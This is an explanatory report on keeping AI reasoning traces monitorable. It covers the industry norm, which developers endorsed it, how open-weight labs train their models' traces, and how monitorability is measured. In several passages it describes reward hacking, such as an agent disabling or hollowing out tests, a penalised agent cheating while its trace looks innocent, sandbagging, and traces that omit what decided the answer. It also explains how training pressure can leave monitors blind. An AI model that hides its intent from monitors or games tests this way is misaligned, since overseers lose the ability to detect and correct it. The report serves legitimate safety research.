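# Open-weight reasoning models, non-signatory developers and the norm of keeping AI reasoning monitorable

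## What the monitorability norm asks and which developers have taken it up

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question or takes an action. The text of those steps is called its chain of thought (CoT), or trace. When the model works as an agent, running commands or editing code, the trace often states what the agent is about to do and why. A second program, a monitor, can read the trace and raise an alarm before any harm occurs. Since 2025, researchers at several Western AI companies have asked developers to avoid training and design choices that would make traces less useful for monitoring, and this request has become something like an industry norm. However, many of the strongest reasoning models that anyone may download come from companies, most of them Chinese, whose staff took no part in the appeal.

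### Why hard problems leave a written record

Before reasoning models existed, users obtained a chain of thought by asking a chatbot to "think step by step". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) distinguishes those steps from a reasoning model's trace. A chatbot's steps are part of its reply, so the training that makes replies polite and harmless shapes them too. A reasoning model learns to write its trace through reinforcement learning, which makes text that preceded a high score more likely. In the simplest case, the score depends only on the final answer or action, so training favours whatever intermediate text helps to reach the right result. That can include text an ordinary reply would leave out, such as a plan to cheat.

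The design of the models is a second reason to expect useful text in the trace. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed at the same position or earlier ones, but nothing flows from an upper layer back down to a lower one. With L layers, a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can run for only about L steps. Writing a token raises this limit because the model takes its own output back in at the bottom of the stack. After T written tokens, the longest possible chain is roughly T × L steps. People multiplying long numbers on paper write down partial products for a similar reason.

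*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the position paper at the centre of the norm, argues from the architecture that the trace serves as working memory, so a long enough calculation has to pass through it. The paper also claims that humans can by default understand the trace. This second claim rests on habit, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, but a strong tendency towards normal language, acquired from human text early in training, keeps it from doing so. Even if both claims hold, a trace might contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's internal numbers. The paper also leaves open whether the gravest harms require hard reasoning at all, though it considers this likely for acts that need planning and concealment, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to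 an outside machine.

The difficulty at which a model needs to write out its reasoning varies by model and is rising. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by an OpenAI team including Pachocki, traces part of the change to the first stage of training, finding that base models that predict text better can work out more without writing it down. The team calls its measures imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill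 and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's own pre-release testing that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

### A readable trace can omit what decided the answer

Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice chemistry question along with a stray note saying the answer is C. The model picks A without the note and C with it. When it picks C, its reasoning trace gives a few lines of chemistry leading to that answer and never mentions the note.

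The trace is visible if the developer lets outsiders read it in raw form, and it is legible because any chemist can follow it. It is not faithful, because it leaves out the factor that produced the answer. A monitor checking whether the note swayed the model would fail, so the trace is not monitorable for that purpose.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in April 2025. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, in 39%. Those rates may overstate how often the written reasoning was unfaithful, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the mention test passed other tests of faithfulness.

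Unfaithful traces can still be good evidence. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out a step of the computation, but a monitor that can multiply 2 by 2 doesn't need that step. For this reason OpenAI, where they work, measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only so far as it affects monitoring. They argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure.

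OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's behaviour, so it depends on the monitor and the question as well as the model. OpenAI found most of the frontier models it tested fairly monitorable, but the score was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning about pleasing the user. A reasoning trace can even mislead a monitor. Exame reports that in a simulated security test by AISI, a monitoring model missed 19% of violations when it had only the action log and 51% when it also had the full trace. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of cases nor a cause. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word monitorability more broadly, for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. The norm is narrower and concerns what a monitor can learn from the trace.

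### From a training experiment to a set of recommendations

The case for leaving traces alone goes back to an experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The researchers gave an agent partly finished code and told it to make every test pass. Agents often cheat at such tasks, for instance by switching the tests off, a behaviour known as reward hacking. OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, as a monitor, which caught far more cheating when it had the agent's trace as well as its actions. The researchers then lowered the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace. The agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor caught almost none of the cheating that remained.

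OpenAI published two traces that show the change. The agent without the penalty writes out a plan to skip all tests and carries it out. The penalised agent writes about where the bug might be, then replaces a test's check with a line of code that does nothing. The monitor in this part of the study saw only the trace, so the result shows that training can ruin the trace as evidence, but not that such cheating would get past someone who inspected the code.

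Direct pressure on the chain of thought means training that rewards or penalises the content of the trace, not only the result. OpenAI recommended, based on the experiment, that developers of frontier reasoning models avoid strong pressure of this kind. It did not rule out light pressure, which had produced somewhat more capable and better-behaved models, but urged "extreme caution" because a developer would struggle to notice when a model begins to hide its intent. Traces not subjected to this pressure may contain material unfit for customers, so OpenAI suggested using a separate model to summarise or clean them before display.

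In the July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues describe risks beyond direct pressure on the trace. Traces could drift away from plain language simply because developers scale up reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than clear prose. Training final answers to look agreeable may also make the trace agreeable, since the same weights produce both. New architectures could let a model carry out long reasoning in its internal numbers, without needing text.

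The position paper's recommendations are modest. Developers should build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the technical documents that accompany a model's release), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A company whose model loses monitorability during training might go back to an earlier saved version. One that adopts an architecture without a readable trace might disclose and explain the choice in the system card. The paper does not rule out training the chain of thought. A developer could justify rewarding good reasoning steps if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly less monitorable. The paper also warns that a firm promise to preserve traces in their present form might shut out better safety methods.

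In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, turned the argument into recommended "industry norms". Its *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeats the call for published evaluations and recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It is more specific than the position paper in saying that developers should prefer not to train traces to "look nice", and that they should prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can read a model's internals equally well. The Forum gives the example that a company might forgo an algorithm change that makes the model slightly more capable but its trace much less legible.

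OpenAI's December 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computing time and usually means losing a little capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Both of the Forum's more specific preferences begin with "all else equal", and under the brief, other considerations may override them. This makes the norm easy to endorse and its breaches hard for outsiders to prove. A critic would have to show that the developer weighed the considerations wrongly, usually without access to the facts it weighed.

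The norm does not require developers to show reasoning traces to the public, so a developer can follow it in full while publishing only a summary. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend for or against showing traces to users. They note that users could report problems they see, but that a company that publishes traces has a reason to train them to look safe. The Frontier Model Forum gives much the same reason for not recommending public disclosure.

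### Who has signed what

The position paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta, Amazon and the start-up Magic. Most of the rest came from AISI (six) and research groups such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. Four other people endorsed the paper: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

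According to a note on its first page, the paper gives the views of the individual authors "and not necessarily of their affiliated institutions", so the eleven names from Google DeepMind do not commit Google to anything. People who give such endorsements may also change employers. Tomek Korbak, the first-named author, was at AISI when the paper appeared, co-wrote an OpenAI article in March 2026, and had left OpenAI by the time its November study came out.

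OpenAI has gone further than the paper by making commitments in its own name. Its March 2026 article, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, refers to an "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of frontier reasoning models. OpenAI also promises to report CoT controllability in future system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Controllability is how well a model can shape its own trace on instruction, for example by writing only in lowercase or avoiding a given word. A high value is a warning sign because a model that can do this might also be able to keep a plan out of its trace. No frontier model in that study complied more than 15.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 60.9% on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, according to its system card as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

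OpenAI has changed the wording of its commitment. In March it spoke of not applying direct pressure, without qualification. In April Guan and colleagues wrote on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company aims to avoid "strong" direct pressure, which is closer to the 2025 recommendation. They promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important layer of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI has also added full results to the system cards of four existing models and released most of its test sets so that other developers can report the same figures. But it has not said in either text how much pressure counts as strong, and the condition on reporting leaves it free to stop if its strategy changes.

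The evidence that Anthropic has such a policy is second-hand. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi quotes the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote in response to OpenAI's 2025 recommendation that Anthropic had also declared this its policy. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning trace to training pressure in around 8% of training episodes.

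None of these texts is binding, and newer arrangements for outside scrutiny had not changed that by December 2026. In the autumn, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories signed an accord at the White House that provides for external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will test the claim that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. This is closer to an outside check on monitorability than anything in the earlier texts, but it gives Apollo access to evidence without requiring OpenAI to keep its traces monitorable. Inc. Russia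 reports that AISI has announced draft industry standards, also voluntary, that will cover the monitoring of frontier models.

"Signatory" is therefore a loose word, because it covers both a company with a published commitment, such as OpenAI, and a company like Amazon, where one employee put his name to a paper. "Participant" is more accurate for both.

### The developers outside, and what open weights allow

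The 45 authors and endorsers include no employees of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, ByteDance or Xiaomi. They also include no one from Mistral in France, or from Nvidia or xAI in the United States, so participation does not divide simply between the West and China. The list is also little evidence of how developers behave, since it only records who agreed to put their name to the text. A developer that never saw the text may still leave its models' reasoning traces alone in training, or have its own policy on the matter, and a participant may fail to do what its staff endorsed.

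Most of these outside developers are known for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University survey of the Chinese field (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), calls a model open-weight when anyone can download, use and modify its weights. Users can then run the model on hardware they choose, outside the developer's app or paid interface. Developers seldom release the training data or training code along with the weights.

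In 2024, Alibaba licensed some versions of its Qwen2.5 model for research only, and DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model limited large-scale commercial use. The reasoning models and other flagship releases that followed in 2025 had far fewer licence conditions.

| Developer | Model family | Licence | Point of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | Includes a grant of patent rights |
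| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | No grant of patent rights |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Requires attribution above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | MIT | No grant of patent rights |

Terms this permissive let buyers, rivals and hobbyists retrain the model, including the way it reasons, and pass the result on, and many do. In September 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, models built on Chinese originals made up 63% of all new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. They count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. They also found that OpenAI and Mistral were the only non-Chinese developers among the 25 top-scoring open models of December 2025. OpenAI's entry, gpt-oss-120b, shows that participants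 publish weights too.

Developers' documentation varies more than their licences do. DeepSeek followed its first technical report on R1 with a peer-reviewed version that includes a 12-page safety report, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section on safety evaluations. Meinhardt and her co-authors write that R1 exposes its chains of thought for transparency and to allow distillation (training another model on its outputs). DeepSeek therefore makes its model's reasoning more visible than the norm calls for.

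OpenAI was able to include two such models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, in its own monitorability tests because their raw traces are open to others. The second is a small Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its own larger model. Neither the position paper nor the Forum's brief addresses which of the two companies should report on such a model's monitorability, or who should do so once a third party has retrained it.

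## How open-weight developers train the reasoning their models show

Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its reasoning traces, but the weights hold no record of what the developer rewarded during training. Outsiders learn that from the release's technical report, if the developer discloses it. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 is unusually detailed. Training for most open-weight reasoning models that year followed a similar order: fine-tuning on selected traces, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and then training on preferences about what a good reply looks like. Each step can change what a model writes in its trace.

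### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

R1 grew out of an experiment called R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The model earned reward for a correct answer and for placing its reasoning between two markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on a US mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. However, the traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English.

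The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), explains why a trace changes even when the reward depends only on the answer. For each question the model writes 16 outputs, and each output receives a reward r. Its advantage is then

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 outputs are correct, each correct output has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of an output more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, so whether the answer is correct also determines whether the trace before it becomes more or less likely.

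To make a model suitable for users, DeepSeek returned to the base model and started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts. The team gathered thousands of prompts, sampled several R1-Zero outputs for each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek favoured first-person reasoning that starts by making sense of the problem and later reflects on and checks the work.

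At this stage, DeepSeek rewrites R1-Zero's traces and trains the new model to imitate them, so the model learns to reason from text that differs from what led R1-Zero to its answers. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 often writes "I". Guo and colleagues describe the motive as "primarily product-driven" and concede that the resulting style may "elicit unwarranted trust from users". They attribute R1's vivid reasoning style mainly to DeepSeek's own engineering and warn readers not to mistake it for human-like intelligence.

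DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning. It kept the reward for correct answers and added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. This puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, but the pressure is mild because the score does not depend on what the words mean. In a test on a smaller model, language mixing grew steadily worse without the reward and stayed under control with it. The reward did not hurt the model's mathematics results, but it slightly lowered its coding results.

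DeepSeek then used the partly trained model to generate data for a second round of supervised fine-tuning. It sampled several outputs for each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. It also discarded traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and for some of these it prompted its V3 model to write a trace before the answer. Its style rules asked for short paragraphs and a conversational tone without technical formatting. Guo and colleagues call the results "artificial reasoning traces" and say they helped the model interpret what users ask for.

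This round applies no reward to the trace, but the selection removes correct answers with untidy traces from the training data, however informative those traces are. On a coding problem, for example, a block of code can make a trace untidy, even though it may be the part that best shows how the model got its program to pass.

In the final stage, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning again, on a mix of reasoning problems and general requests. It still used rules to score the reasoning problems, and it kept the language reward. For the general requests, it used two reward models, which are networks trained to score responses. DeepSeek had the helpfulness model score only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored both the trace and the answer. DeepSeek had trained it on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. A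 trace that contains a method for building an explosive could therefore lower the score even if the final answer is a refusal.

DeepSeek used the two reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer training against such models could lead to reward hacking. In one run it documented, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell.

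The harmlessness reward is the part of DeepSeek's training recipe closest to what OpenAI warned about when its penalised agent went on cheating without writing down its plans. DeepSeek had a practical reason for the reward, since users see R1's traces and dangerous instructions are as harmful there as in the answer. Because DeepSeek penalised unsafe content and OpenAI penalised evidence of cheating on tests, OpenAI's result does not establish that R1 learned to conceal anything. Guo and colleagues' scores for each training stage measure capability, so they do not show whether the last 400 steps changed how much the trace reveals about harmful intent.

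### Four other recipes from 2025

In 2025, a group of AI safety researchers compared the R1 report with reports on five other open-weight models. They found that many developers did not state how much they had trained the reasoning trace itself. Where a report omitted this, the researchers sometimes made an assumption, and the one about Alibaba's Qwen3 mattered most.

Alibaba's report describes four stages of training. The first was fine-tuning on reasoning traces, after Alibaba had removed those that showed guesswork, contradicted their own final answer or made no sense. The second was reinforcement learning on hard problems with checkable answers. The third, called thinking-mode fusion, used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer without a trace when the prompt contains a certain tag. The last was reinforcement learning on 20 kinds of task, including alignment with human preferences.

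The report does not specify whether the preference rewards in that last stage depended on the trace or only on the answer. The reviewers assumed that they depended on the trace, because Alibaba publishes its weights and has to follow strict Chinese Communist Party guidelines. Such guidelines give a developer a motive to keep certain text out of its traces, but Alibaba could instead have filtered its fine-tuning data or screened the output of its own service. DeepSeek uses a separate risk-control system alongside R1, and it withheld the trace from one of its two reward models. Alibaba may have scored all, some or none of its traces.

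Thinking-mode fusion produces a model that anyone can switch to answering without a reasoning trace, which leaves a monitor that relies on the trace with nothing to analyze. It does not alter the content of the traces the model does produce.

For GLM-4.5, Z.ai trained three expert models from the same base, one for reasoning, one for general chat and one for agent tasks, and distilled them into a single model. The reviewers could not tell what pressure training put on the reasoning trace in any of the three. They were concerned that the experts may have learned different habits. If so, the final model might reason openly on a mathematics question but differently when it operates a computer, and a test using only mathematics questions would miss the difference.

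MiniMax went further than DeepSeek. It began M1's reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness and format, then gradually mixed in general tasks scored by reward models. According to the reviewers, MiniMax states explicitly that it trained the chain of thought against these models, and the training was heavy. The reward models favoured long outputs, so M1 learned to write longer ones to get higher scores. MiniMax watched for this problem during training and recalibrated the reward models when it appeared. The problem shows how readily a trace adapts to whatever scores it. M1's extra length came from the scoring, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for more careful thought.

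Moonshot, by contrast, penalised length so strongly in Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning seldom runs beyond a paragraph, so K2 is hardly a reasoning model in the usual sense. A length penalty discourages every additional sentence regardless of content, including those useful to a monitor. It can also encourage dense wording that is hard for people to follow. Moonshot applied preference training both before and after the reasoning stage, and the reviewers could not establish whether the later reward model had access to the reasoning trace.

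### How a tidier trace can be worse evidence

A monitor can detect misbehavior only if a misbehaving model's reasoning trace differs from a well-behaved model's. Tidying traces can make them easier to read but also remove that difference.

Suppose a developer samples 100 programs that pass their tests, and 20 of them cheat. In 15 of those cases the reasoning trace mentions the cheating, and in the other five it describes ordinary debugging. A monitor that reads the traces can catch the 15. If the developer then discards traces that look bad, this removes those 15 examples and leaves 85, of which five cheat. Cheating has fallen from 20% to about 6%, but a model fine-tuned on this set learns from examples in which cheating always comes with an innocent explanation. Someone reading a sample of the traces would think the data had improved a lot.

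None of the filters described above targets admissions of cheating, though Qwen3's filter for guesswork comes closest. When a model guesses correctly, a trace that admits the guess is accurate, and a monitor could use it to flag the answer as unreliable. The effect of filtering out such traces depends on how well the filter also recognises guesses that the trace doesn't admit. If it catches those too, Alibaba ends up with a model that guesses less, but otherwise the model may keep guessing and present the result as reasoning.

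Rewriting carries a related risk, because an annotator who turns a rough trace into a smooth first-person narrative does not know which parts of the trace the model relied on. The annotator might remove an aside that looks like noise but was where the calculation changed course. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten traces then learns to produce a plausible narrative and may do some of its reasoning outside it. Later reinforcement learning could partly correct this, because it favours traces that help the model reach right answers. DeepSeek did apply it after training on the rewritten examples.

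Developers also have good reason to tidy the trace somewhat. R1-Zero's traces, which were left entirely alone, were hard to read, and a trace that no one can follow is of little use to a monitor. A reward for keeping to one language gives a model no obvious reason to conceal a plan, since a plan to cheat written in English earns as much as an honest one. The danger is greater when the reward depends on content, such as harmlessness, because the model can raise its score by leaving out the incriminating sentence.

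### What developers disclose about the 2026 models

All of the models above now have successors. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Their training method is closer to GLM-4.5's than to R1's. DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then uses more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single student model, through on-policy distillation.

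In this procedure the student writes an output of its own, trace included, and a teacher supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token at each point. Training minimises a weighted sum, over the teachers, of

D(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. The penalty is large where the student favours a token that the teacher would hardly ever write. If the student gives a 10% chance to a word that would begin an admission, and the teacher gives it 0.1%, that word alone adds about 0.46 to the penalty. It would add nothing if the teacher also gave it 10%.

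Distillation of this kind trains the trace token by token to imitate the teachers' traces, without adding a new standard for how a trace should look. Its effect therefore depends on how DeepSeek rewarded the specialists that served as teachers. The V4 report is less specific about this than the R1 report. It states that DeepSeek applied different length penalties to produce three modes, which range from no written reasoning to the longest traces. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek replaced its earlier reward models with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it against a set of criteria. The report says that this model evaluates "policy trajectories". In reinforcement learning, a trajectory usually means everything the trained model produced, which would include the trace, but the passage does not confirm this.

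Unusually, the model under training also does the scoring, and DeepSeek trains it to generate responses and score them at the same time. If the trace is part of what it scores, the same network learns to write reasoning and to judge it. A separate monitor might not share that network's blind spots.

Some of V4's design choices make its reasoning easier to monitor. In agent work, the standard instructions tell the model to finish its reasoning before it calls a tool, which gives a monitor something to read before the model acts. The model also keeps its earlier reasoning in context for the whole conversation, whereas V3.2 discarded it whenever the user sent a new message. In V4's most thorough mode, the instructions tell it to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis, though this does not guarantee a complete trace.

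Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes the training stages of the model that the company released in February, starting with supervised fine-tuning. In coding and agent examples, Z.ai leaves the model's mistakes in the text but excludes them from what the model learns to imitate, so that it can learn to correct an error without learning to make it. This preserves more of the record than deleting the examples would, because both the mistake and its correction stay in the text.

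Z.ai then uses reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code, with what it calls binary outcome rewards, which score each result as either right or wrong. A later stage trains general behaviour with fixed rules and two kinds of reward model. Its aims include logical consistency, fluent language and a natural, empathetic manner, and Z.ai uses responses by human experts as examples of good style. Finally, Z.ai distils from the earlier stages to restore skills that the model lost during training.

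These general rewards matter much more for monitoring if they are applied to the trace. A reward for empathy would then train the model's reasoning to sound considerate, making the trace less useful to a monitor looking for hostile intent. If the reward were applied only to answers, it would affect the trace only indirectly. *GLM-5* uses the word "responses" throughout its account of this stage and does not state whether a response includes the thinking before it. Z.ai has since released more GLM-5 models, and their training may differ.

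It is still unclear how developers trained the reasoning of two of the newest models. One is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July 2026. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Being able to monitor a model's plans is especially important when it has such skills. But we can't infer how Moonshot rewarded K3's reasoning from its size or scores, and K2's training recipe is a poor guide because K2 wrote so little reasoning.

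Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. Five days later, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the company published a technical post about a fault that made the model repeat the same tool call. Xiaomi explained how it counted repetitions and gave the exact time at which it had replaced the affected service. The disclosure was candid, but the count covers tool names and their inputs, so it is evidence about the model's actions and not about how Xiaomi trained its reasoning. Xiaomi also released the replacement under the same model names, so a test of "MiMo-V2.6-Pro" should record the date as well as the name.

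### A participant's open-weight release

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, a few weeks after several of its researchers had signed the position paper. In the model card, OpenAI states that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought of either model, citing its own experiment and the position paper as reasons. It hoped that this would let developers build their own monitors and let researchers study monitorability.

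OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that the reasoning traces may contain invented facts and language that breaks its safety policies, and it repeats its earlier advice to filter or summarise them before display. It left this work to whoever deploys the model, while DeepSeek had used training to make its model's traces presentable. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can ignore the advice and show users the unfiltered traces.

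The statement that there was "no direct pressure" is also compatible with considerable influence on the trace. OpenAI taught gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests with deliberative alignment, a method that includes supervised fine-tuning on example traces that reason about the company's safety rules. The reward in the later reinforcement learning does not depend on the trace, but the examples still teach the model what such reasoning should look like. A Chinese developer that fine-tuned on curated examples and scored only answers would likewise influence the trace without direct pressure.

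A developer can publish weights without training its reasoning traces for appearance, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and this weakens that part of the reviewers' argument about Qwen3. OpenAI, the participant, was also no more candid than DeepSeek about this kind of training. OpenAI said it had avoided it, and DeepSeek described doing it in enough detail for critics to object. Outsiders have to take both companies at their word.

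| Model | Pressure on the trace | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Rewritten and filtered examples; language reward; harmlessness reward on trace and answer | Explicit at each stage |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Filtering for guesswork, contradictions and nonsense; preference rewards possibly on the trace | Filtering explicit; reach of preference rewards unstated |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | Distillation from three experts; rewards on their traces unknown | Unclear |
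| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Heavy training against reward models | Explicit, according to the 2025 reviewers |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Strong length penalty; preference rewards possibly on the trace | Length penalty explicit; reach of preference rewards unclear |
| gpt-oss (2025) | No direct pressure; fine-tuning on example traces about safety rules | Explicit |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Outcome rewards for reasoning; style and quality rewards possibly on the trace | Reward types explicit; whether they cover the trace unstated |
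| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Length penalties; distillation from specialists; generative reward model probably reads the trace | Length penalties explicit; what the reward model reads left ambiguous |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Not established | Not established |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | Not established | Fault in tool calls explained; training of the trace not established |

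## How monitorable the published reasoning is when it is tested

A technical report can disclose how a developer trained its model's reasoning traces, but finding out how much a monitor can learn from them requires testing. Anyone with the weights can run these tests. By October 2026, researchers had tested models from outside developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and Nvidia) alongside open-weight models from OpenAI and Google. The outside developers' models don't score consistently worse. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, and some of that variation comes from the tests themselves.

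### Planting a hint

The oldest design is the hint test that Anthropic ran in April 2025, when DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend heavily on the set-up. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on R1 and found a rate of 74.8%. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed between the tests, and its judge counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. None of these would mean that DeepSeek had made R1's reasoning more candid.

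A model can also match a hint by chance. Suppose it picks answer C in 20% of runs without a hint. When a hint points to C, the model would have picked C in some runs anyway, and a trace from those runs that doesn't mention the hint leaves nothing out. Comparing one run with the hint to one without it can't distinguish these cases from those where the hint decided the answer.

OpenAI's score avoids this problem by running each question many times with and without the cue. Suppose a cue raises the share of runs that end in the hinted answer from 20% to 80%. The total effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and at least 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the hinted answers given with the cue are due to it. Nobody can tell which runs make up that 75%, so the monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least 75% of the hinted answers. If it flags 45%, it gets 0.45/0.75 = 0.6.

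A monitor that flags every run has perfect sensitivity, so the score, called g-mean², multiplies sensitivity by specificity, the share of unaffected runs that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.54, and one that flags every run scores zero. Some researchers report the square root instead, which would be 0.73 in the first example, so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale.

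This score is unreliable when a cue has little effect. If a cue raises the rate of hinted answers from 50% to 52%, it accounts for only about 4% of those answers, so a monitor that flags one in 25 of them gets a perfect sensitivity score. OpenAI also uses only 30 runs with the cue and 30 without, so a difference of that size often arises by chance. Guan and colleagues found that such noise had misled them. During one of OpenAI's large training runs, the score for sandbagging (giving wrong answers on purpose) appeared to fall late in training, as if the model had begun to hide what it was doing. When they inspected the samples, they found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the cue called for. The model was mostly making ordinary mistakes, so the monitor had no sandbagging to detect.

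They now split the 30 pairs of runs. A question qualifies only if the cue's effect across 18 of the pairs is more than 1.96 times its standard error, and the score then comes from the other 12. A cue that moves the rate from 20% to 80% passes easily, since the effect needs to exceed only about 26 percentage points. A cue that moves it from 20% to 30% would usually fail, so the score mostly reflects strong influences on a model's answers and reveals little about slight ones. OpenAI withholds a result when fewer than 10% of the questions show a usable effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, sets its cut-off at 5%.

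### OpenAI's suite and the first outside models

OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments in December 2025, with three kinds of test. The first uses planted cues. In the second, experts list the few ways to solve a problem, for example by naming the theorems a physics question requires, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check in the model's output, such as whether an agent cheated on a coding task.

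OpenAI also compared monitors that read the trace with monitors that saw only actions and final answers. The monitors with the trace did substantially better in almost every setting, and extra reasoning time helped them more. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but two runs are too few to show what much larger ones would do.

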